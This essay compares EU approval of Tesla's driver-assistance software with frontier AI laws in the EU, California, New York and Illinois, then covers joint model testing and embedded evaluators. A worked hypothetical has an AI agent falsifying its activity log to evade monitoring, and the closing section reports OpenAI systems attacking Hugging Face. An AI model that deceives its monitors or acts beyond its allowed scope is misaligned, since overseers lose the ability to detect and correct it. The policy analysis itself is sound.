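Some cities banned older cars from polluted areas. They often used the Euro standards to decide which cars to exclude, and at least four treated petrol and diesel cars of the same standard alike. A city could therefore admit a Euro 5 diesel that emitted several times its limit and exclude an older petrol car that was cleaner on the road. These local rules were stricter than the EU's, but they relied on the same certificates, which did not reflect how much the diesels emitted on the road.

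## The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system

Regulation 2018/858, which tightened EU car approval after the diesel scandal, also lets a national authority approve technology that doesn't comply with existing technical rules. Tesla used this exemption for software that steers the car and takes over many other driving tasks, on city streets and motorways, while a human driver supervises. Tesla called the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until October 2026, when it changed the name in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving.

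Despite the system's original name, the driver remains responsible throughout. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. Sensors monitor them, and those who repeatedly stop paying attention temporarily lose access to the system.

### How Article 39 works

Under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval for new technology is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Unlike an ordinary type approval, it extends to other countries only if other governments agree.

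1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It must explain why the technology is incompatible with existing rules and supply test results proving that it is at least as safe as those rules require.
2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send the Commission and the other states a file containing the manufacturer's reasons, safety measures and test results.
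3. Any other state may accept the provisional approval for its own territory by writing to the first authority, or it may wait.
4. A committee of member states votes on whether the Commission should authorise the approval for the whole EU. A yes takes the same majority as for the cloud security scheme: at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 percent of the population.
5. If the Commission authorises the approval, it is valid for at least 36 months, possibly with restrictions such as a limit on the number of vehicles. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

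After a refusal, cars built under the provisional approval could still go on sale in the states that had accepted it. The article doesn't mention software that a manufacturer can switch off remotely.

Tesla needed the exemption because its system does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. Ford had already used Article 39 for a system that allows hands-free driving on motorways.

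Equivalent safety is fairly easy to prove for a new kind of headlamp, because an engineer can measure its light, but much harder for software that drives while a person watches. The software's safety depends partly on whether people keep paying attention after months of uneventful trips, which a test track can't reproduce.

An authorisation would also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 would then require the Commission to propose changes to the UN regulation. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a letter from the watchdog group European Transport Safety Council, argues that this makes the vote a major policy decision. Yet the committee meets in private, and outsiders have no formal opportunity to comment.

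### From first contact to a possible vote

Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reports that Tesla approached RDW in late 2024. RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026 and says it examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half. Tesla was still pressing for vehicle tests to begin in November 2024, so the testing itself probably took closer to 17 months.

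Lithuania and Estonia accepted the approval in May, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, and Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June. By early October, seven states had followed the Netherlands. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* gives a total of twelve on 2 December, with Italy the most recent. That total appears to include the Netherlands, since Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) counted the Netherlands and "nearly a dozen" others two days later.

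The committee discussed the system in May and planned a second discussion for 30 June. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reported a postponement in late November, and a vote is now possible on 15 December. On 4 December, the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour.

Germany has not accepted the Dutch approval, but its transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). If France, Germany and all twelve states that allow the system vote yes, Tesla will have 14 votes and need one more. But states that accepted the provisional approval don't have to vote yes, and states that haven't accepted it may still support the system.

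### Pressure on the Dutch authority

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries and published its findings on 7 October 2026. According to the Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the review's terms.

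Tesla first pressed RDW about timing. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes a November 2024 message in which a Tesla employee called it "mission critical for our leadership" to start vehicle tests that month. The employee added that Tesla's leaders would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met the date.

European rules make manufacturers pay for these reviews, and in April 2025 Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. It refused to pay until it received an hour-by-hour account of the work of every RDW employee on the project, and it didn't want to pay for five of them to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

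A customer may reasonably question an invoice, but RDW offered to discuss doing less work when it could have explained the work instead. The bill was not obviously excessive, since British certification programmes could cost up to £1 million.

Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to witness the tests. RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. This may be adequate for a simple test, such as checking whether a car stops at a red light, but the inspector sees only what the cameras show.

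In another exchange, Tesla resisted a meeting about the software updates it sends to cars over the internet. An RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to go too deeply into technical details and didn't question the quality of Tesla's process. This concession may matter more than the remote tests, because a later update can change how an approved car drives.

Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails themselves, but said that it assesses systems from all manufacturers "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

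Tesla also used public pressure. At its November 2025 shareholder meeting, chief executive Elon Musk encouraged customers to press European regulators for approval. So many customers sent emails that a Tesla policy manager apologised to a Norwegian official and said such emails usually didn't help. Also in November, RDW confirmed that it expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but said this was not yet certain. It granted the approval in April, so it didn't simply follow Tesla's timetable.

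### Tesla's safety statistics

In November 2024 Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD made roads safer. In April 2026 it sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that Teslas using FSD travel over seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

Independent researchers told Reuters that these figures were highly misleading. Tesla counted crashes of its own cars that triggered an airbag, but compared them with an American crash rate that includes much less severe accidents. The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks some newer safety features. The estimate of lives saved assumes that Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

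Tesla's European study had different problems. It compared professional Tesla drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving by hand. The professionals had driven too few miles for Tesla to compare crash rates, so it counted events such as hard braking and honking instead. Seven researchers examined the study for Reuters, and all concluded that it contained no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

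RDW replied that it doesn't rely on marketing claims or external statistics and had done its own tests on tracks and public roads. It also said it had validated and audited the data Tesla collected during those tests. RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

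If RDW ignored Tesla's statistics, the faults in those statistics don't undermine its decision. But the statistics may have influenced other governments. A Greek regulator supported approval by citing accident data "from the other side of the Atlantic", and the Greek transport ministry wouldn't say whether the data came from Tesla.

Tesla later published figures from five European countries, based on more than 100 million kilometres driven between April and August 2026. Reuters reports that cars with FSD had 12 collisions and manually driven cars had 627. A fair comparison has to account for the distance driven in each mode and for drivers choosing when to switch the system on.

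Even then, data on this scale can provide little evidence about deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary driving causes one death per 200 million kilometres. A system that was no safer would cause half a death on average in 100 million kilometres, so it would be unsurprising to see no deaths over that distance.

### Evidence of forum shopping

Forum shopping concerns the choice of authority, and the emails are about how Tesla treated RDW after choosing it. Good evidence of forum shopping would be an internal Tesla memo comparing how strict the authorities were, an earlier application that another country had refused or seemed likely to refuse, or a finding that RDW had accepted weaker evidence from Tesla than it required from other manufacturers. Pressure on a certifier can weaken a review as much as forum shopping can, but it happens under any system in which applicants deal directly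 with their assessors.

Tesla also had ordinary reasons to choose RDW. The authority issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, and its officials already knew Tesla's cars, having approved the Model 3 for Europe in 2019.

The long review and the large bill suggest that RDW did substantial work, although a review can also take a long time because the product repeatedly fails to meet the requirements. Other regulators' doubts don't prove that RDW was lenient, since several regulators expressed them before seeing the Dutch evidence.

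The freedom to choose an authority may still have affected the review. A remark about goodwill matters more when the applicant can take its next product to another country. Article 39 makes a lenient authority less useful to applicants, because the first approval covers only one country. But a sympathetic first authority still helps, because it writes the file that other governments read and argues for the product in committee.

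### How objecting governments changed the software

The software originally let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. An investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency wrote in April that he was "quite surprised" to learn this, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. The Swedish Transport Administration, a separate body, urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*).

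France objected to the system's speed setting and driver monitoring. It said it would oppose the system in its existing form, and in September it announced its own tests. Germany complained that the name misled consumers, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Regulators also praised the system. A Danish official wrote that the cars had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

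Tesla then made several changes.

| Feature | Earlier version | Version by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above the speed limit | Up to 50% | Up to 10%, returning to zero each time the car starts |
| Name in Europe | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Hands on the wheel | Not generally required | Required above 130 km/h |
| Warnings to inattentive drivers | Later | Earlier |

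*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the lower speed margin on 3 November at Tesla's request. The highest setting on a street with a 50 km/h limit fell from 75 to 55 km/h.

The lower margin helps only if the car identifies the correct speed limit. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits. If the car misread a 50 km/h limit as 70 km/h, a 10 percent margin would still allow 77 km/h.

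### Did national objections raise the baseline?

France withheld its support until Tesla lowered the margin throughout Europe, including in the Netherlands, where RDW had already approved the higher one. Because the change was not limited to French roads, it was not a national supplement in the strict sense. Article 39 lets a state accept a provisional approval or wait, but has no provision for accepting it with extra national conditions.

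The objecting states made the baseline itself stricter. This protects more people than a national supplement would, because drivers and pedestrians benefit even in countries that had accepted the earlier version. Tesla also avoids maintaining different software for each country.

However, a government's influence depends on its votes. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so they need few allies to keep support for a proposal below the required 65 percent. Sweden has far less power to block one. The Swedish Transport Administration got only part of what it wanted, since the car can still exceed the speed limit.

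Government pressure is the most likely cause of the lower margin. Reuters attributes the changes to pressure from France, Germany and other countries, and Tesla made them shortly before a vote that it badly wanted to win. But Tesla may also have been responding to bad publicity, the Belgian findings or complaints from safety groups, and RDW may have learned from the first months of use. The committee's records, or the correspondence behind the revised list of changes that the Netherlands submitted on 10 November, could help show which of these causes mattered.

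The terms may become stricter still. Jakobi reports that the Commission is drafting a decision for the December meeting, and that all parties consider further technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. France has also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and to respond promptly to feedback from drivers there. This request comes closer to a national supplement, but Article 39 gives France no obvious way to enforce it.

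### What a state can check when the evidence is secret

RDW has not published the evidence behind its approval. In April, its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW told Reuters disclosure would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets, and that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much.

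Article 39 entitles other governments to the file with the test descriptions and results, so they don't have to rely on trust alone. They can also question Dutch officials in committee and test the car themselves, though some questions remain hard to answer.

| Question | How another state could check |
|---|---|
| Which tests did RDW accept, and what were the results? | Read the file |
| Did RDW overlook an important danger? | Compare the file with its own list of risks |
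| Did Tesla's data include every failure? | Obtain the raw data, or trust RDW's audit |
| Does the car cope with local roads and weather? | Run its own tests |
| Do drivers stay attentive after months of use? | Collect data once people are using the system |
| Has an update changed how the car drives? | Require notice of updates and repeat some tests |

Many states seem to have done little of this work. Reuters found in October that other countries' regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote. Tesla had asked Sweden for approval four days after the Dutch decision, before Swedish officials had reviewed any documents. A small country with few specialists may sensibly accept the Dutch assessment, but its acceptance adds no new evidence, so approval in twelve countries supports the system much less than twelve separate assessments would.

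In June, ETSC urged transport ministers to ask for evidence before accepting the approval. Its letter cited two American investigations of FSD, one into cars running red lights and the other into failures to warn the driver. RDW has said publicly that the American and European versions are not comparable. That weakens both the American investigations as evidence against the European version and Tesla's American crash statistics as evidence for it.

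Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its source code and software design, but it is much less clear why that interest should cover the distance RDW tested, the situations it tried, the standard for passing or the number of times a human had to intervene. RDW could publish that information without explaining how the software works, and outside researchers could then look for gaps in the testing on behalf of governments that lack the staff to do so.

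Additional national tests would be most useful where conditions differ from those in the Netherlands. In January a Finnish official questioned whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators also wanted to know how the system would handle moose. Finland could test the car on ice and share the results with the committee before it votes. A few weeks of such tests would probably reveal more than rereading the Dutch file, because they could expose problems that RDW had little opportunity to find.

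## Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the American states

In the EU, the European Commission itself supervises the most capable AI models, so the developer of a frontier model cannot choose which national authority reviews it first, as Tesla could with its software. The EU therefore has a common rule with almost no national layer on top. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, largely in the same words. This is closer to a baseline with supplements, although no state accepts another's checks. The White House and some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI development.

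### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a developer's basic duties, which are to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

More duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

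A code of practice sets out these broad duties in more detail. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it write a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

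Signing the code is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The code has less legal weight than a standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cited this limited effect as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act.

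The AI Office can demand documents from a model's developer, test the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers, but can't use them themselves.

A single supervisor prevents forum shopping between member states, but it also means that no other authority in the EU has a duty to review the same model. If the AI Office lacks the staff to test a model properly, or hesitates to confront a large company, there is no equivalent of the German authority that questioned Italy's approval of Fiat's diesels.

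### High-risk systems and the member states

National authorities have a larger role with high-risk AI systems, which are specific applications such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component in a medical device. The authorities supervise most of these systems once they are on the market. A notified body may also have to assess biometric systems and many products with AI components before sale. The manufacturer can choose that body, as it can for medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

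The July amendments moved some of this work to Brussels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's wider enforcement role among the eight main changes. The office now supervises, with some exceptions, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

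The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, because the standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. The current dates are listed below, including those for December 2026 from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
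| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and labelling by older systems that generate content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and biometrics |
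| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

EU member states can add little to the AI Act, because one of its stated purposes is to stop them from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act allows stricter national rules to protect workers from their employers' AI systems, and stricter limits on police use of facial recognition. It does not cover military or national security uses. Member states also set their own penalty rules for the systems they supervise, within the Act's limits, so the same breach may carry a higher penalty in one country than in another.

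None of these exceptions gives a member state much power over a frontier model. A French law requiring a French test before release would probably conflict with the Act. France could still run the test with the developer's voluntary cooperation, make it a condition of government contracts, or send worrying results to the AI Office.

### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

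The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The comparison below draws on the statutes, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

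| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
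| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Each law centres on the framework, in which a large developer must publish how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. The framework must cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

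No state defines how much risk is too much. Each developer sets that limit in its own framework and breaks the law if it ignores the framework. This gives companies some reason to promise little or write vaguely, since a precise commitment is easier to break. New York's requirement for detail counters that incentive, but only if officials there are willing to reject a vague framework.

The state penalties are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The European maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

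Some differences between the states are smaller than lawyers' summaries suggest. California and Illinois both require large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates. California's requirement came first, and the wording is almost identical, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites the requirement as a way Illinois goes beyond California. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

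### The Illinois audit

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest supplement to the common baseline in American law. California considered audits first. *SB 53*, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a version of the bill that required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. California dropped the audits from the final law. Illinois will start its audits in 2028, two years earlier than California would have.

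From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. This requirement is better than the EU's proposed cloud rules, which would let a provider keep a negative audit opinion to itself and try another firm.

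But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois doesn't assign auditors at random or recheck their work, two measures that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, and it doesn't require companies to change auditors. Even the state normally sees only the redacted report. The audit is also narrow. An auditor who finds that a company followed a weak framework should report that it complied, so a clean report will be better evidence of the company's discipline than of its models' safety.

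As of early December 2026, none of these laws requires a developer to have a safety certificate or a clean report before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois all require a transparency report by the time of release. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement and payment of a share of the administrative costs, but the statement only has to give names, addresses, owners and contacts. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission and meet its own legal duties, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The closest requirement to certification is the outside assessment that some high-risk systems will need from December 2027, which covers the application built on a model.

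### One incident, four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer sells its model worldwide. In March 2027, it discovers that an AI agent working on the company's own code has been falsifying its activity log so that the monitoring software detects nothing unusual. Nobody has been hurt. By noon on Tuesday 2 March, investigators have good reason to think that the model did this to avoid oversight and could do the same in a far more dangerous setting.

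In California, Illinois and New York, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers can therefore settle the hard question of whether the incident qualifies once for all three states. Illinois and New York count 72 hours from the moment the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it does, so both reports are due by noon on Friday 5 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its report is due by 17 March if the company discovered the incident on Tuesday 2 March.

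A report sent by Friday noon meets all three deadlines, and every state can receive the same contents: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. The company sends the report to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's financial services department, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It can correct the report later in every state. This fragmentation is very mild because the extra work is only a few more submissions.

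The EU's AI Act instead defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Falsified logs that caused no such harm may not qualify. A company that signed the code might still have to tell the AI Office about them in a separate document, its report on the model, which it must update when it learns that the risks are materially greater than it had thought.

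If criminals instead used the model to help them break into a hospital's network, and two patients died because doctors couldn't reach their records, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU, whose definition covers deaths that a system causes indirectly. The code gives signatories ten days to make a first report after a death, but only two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, so the American deadline is not always the shortest.

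The same attack might require no report in any of the three states. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here people directed the attack. The two deaths are far below the threshold of 50, and the developer did not lose control of the model in the ordinary sense. A company that built its whole reporting system around New York's 72-hour deadline would report quickly but could still miss an incident that it must report in the EU.

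The size thresholds cause a similar mismatch. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws, however capable it is. Starting by January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. This is sensible because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

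### Who accepts whose rules

All three states have a clause for accepting federal rules, but the clauses differ in scope. Officials in California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty, though New York still requires a copy of each report. The Illinois clause covers the whole law, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. A federal law without that requirement would therefore not release developers from the Illinois law unless Congress expressly overrode it.

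None of the clauses treats compliance with another state's law or the EU's as sufficient. An Illinois audit report does not satisfy any duty in New York, although the auditor will have examined much the same framework. Officials in all three states may pass incident reports to certain other authorities, but no state has to notify the other two. The states agree on most of the requirements but have no arrangement for checking anything once for all of them. In the medical device audit programme, such shared checks save more work than any other part of the common baseline.

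### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) for the spread of a strict rule from a large market to other places. His example was car emissions. Federal law allowed California, which had severe smog, to set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country, and later allowed other states to adopt California's limits. Manufacturers didn't want to lose the California market, so they built cleaner cars for it. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere and some reason to want it imposed on competitors. Congress eventually tightened the national limits towards California's.

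The frontier laws have spread. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text replaced much of New York's original bill, and Illinois modelled its law on both. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging de facto national standard for transparency.

The cause looks different from the one Vogel described, though. Car makers had to design a new product for California, whereas SB 53 made an existing practice mandatory. According to its preamble, the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Several of the leading developers also have their headquarters in California, which gives the state power over them regardless of the size of its market.

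New York's rule also became weaker in some respects as it moved towards California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill required yearly safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut the penalties by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the closer match with California may bring relief to companies that operate in several states. That is a real benefit, but New York moved towards the state that acted first, while Vogel's theory predicts convergence on the stricter rule.

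New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois copied it and added an audit requirement. A national company will plan around the shorter deadline, so California may now get its reports sooner than its own law requires. The audit could have a wider effect, because a developer has little reason to write a separate framework for Illinois, and anyone in California or Finland can read the published report. In this respect a disclosure rule spreads more easily than an emission limit, which let car makers sell dirtier cars outside California.

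Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws in all three states, so other governments learn of them only if officials choose to share them.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can set either a ceiling, like full harmonisation in Europe, or a floor, like minimum harmonisation.

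In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of its budget bill, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the president issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can displace state law if Congress has given it the power to do so. EPIC's claim about agencies therefore depends on whether any existing statute gives an agency that power over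 AI.

Congress could still settle the question. A bipartisan draft sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, appeared in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

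Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' gains in the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

Supporters of a single national rule can point out that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so a strict state in effect legislates for people who can't vote there. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons that no state auditor can match, and it can negotiate mutual recognition with the EU or Britain, which would be much harder for fifty states. California and Illinois apply part of this reasoning within their own borders, since both states' laws forbid cities to regulate frontier developers' catastrophic risks separately.

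The common objection that state laws duplicate work is weaker here, because a company can satisfy three states with one short report, as the log example shows, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above half a billion dollars. The objection would be stronger if twenty states each required their own audit, or if two states gave contradictory orders about the same model.

Defenders of the state laws reply mainly that the federal government has not acted. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. States can also try policies that Congress won't. Nobody yet knows whether yearly audits of frontier developers will find anything useful, and Illinois is due to provide the first evidence from 2028. A three-year freeze starting in 2027 would delay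 that evidence until 2030, although the federal audits in the June draft might provide better evidence sooner.

Audits twice a year across the country could well be worth more than one state's yearly audit, depending on who chooses the auditors and what they examine. The three-year ceiling is harder to justify on safety grounds. If Congress had made the same mistakes, the ceiling would prevent states from requiring a report on something like the hospital attack or lowering the computing threshold. A federal floor would avoid that problem, and the states' equivalence clauses already contain most of the legal provisions needed. A developer could send its incident reports to one federal office, and California and New York could accept them in place of their own. Illinois could keep its audit until the federal one was at least as demanding.

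## Shared evaluation of frontier models with national additions

The EU and American laws mostly have developers assess their own models, so they don't produce a model certificate that another country could recognise. Two existing practices could supply parts of such a certificate. Government institutes have tested models together since 2024, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

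### What government institutes learned by testing together

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third round of tests. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. They tested agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out.

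Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages checked those judgements.

The agents passed about 40 percent of the tests in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall, although they did worse in English in some categories. One model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent, and the other's was about 35 percent. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the difference is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. The tested models are now old, and the lessons about method remain more useful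 than the scores.

The two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Errors of that size can reverse a verdict. If the judge with the 23 percent disagreement rate passed 80 percent of an agent's runs, and every disagreement was a lenient mistake, human reviewers would pass only 57 percent.

The UK led a second group of tests, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of exercises, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed the settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes, and small changes to the instructions or tools also produced almost none.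 But the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

Earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could greatly alter results. In this one the effects were mixed, but it tested few models and had limited statistical power. An institute therefore can't assume that a setting won't affect the next model's results just because it made no difference to the last model's.

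The exercises don't oblige any government to accept another's results, but they have made it easier to divide the work. Some members have continued in smaller groups. For example, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An institute that receives a finished model learns little about what happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Its main example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says a test of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier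 in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does the kind of work it recommends, but its point about timing is sound.

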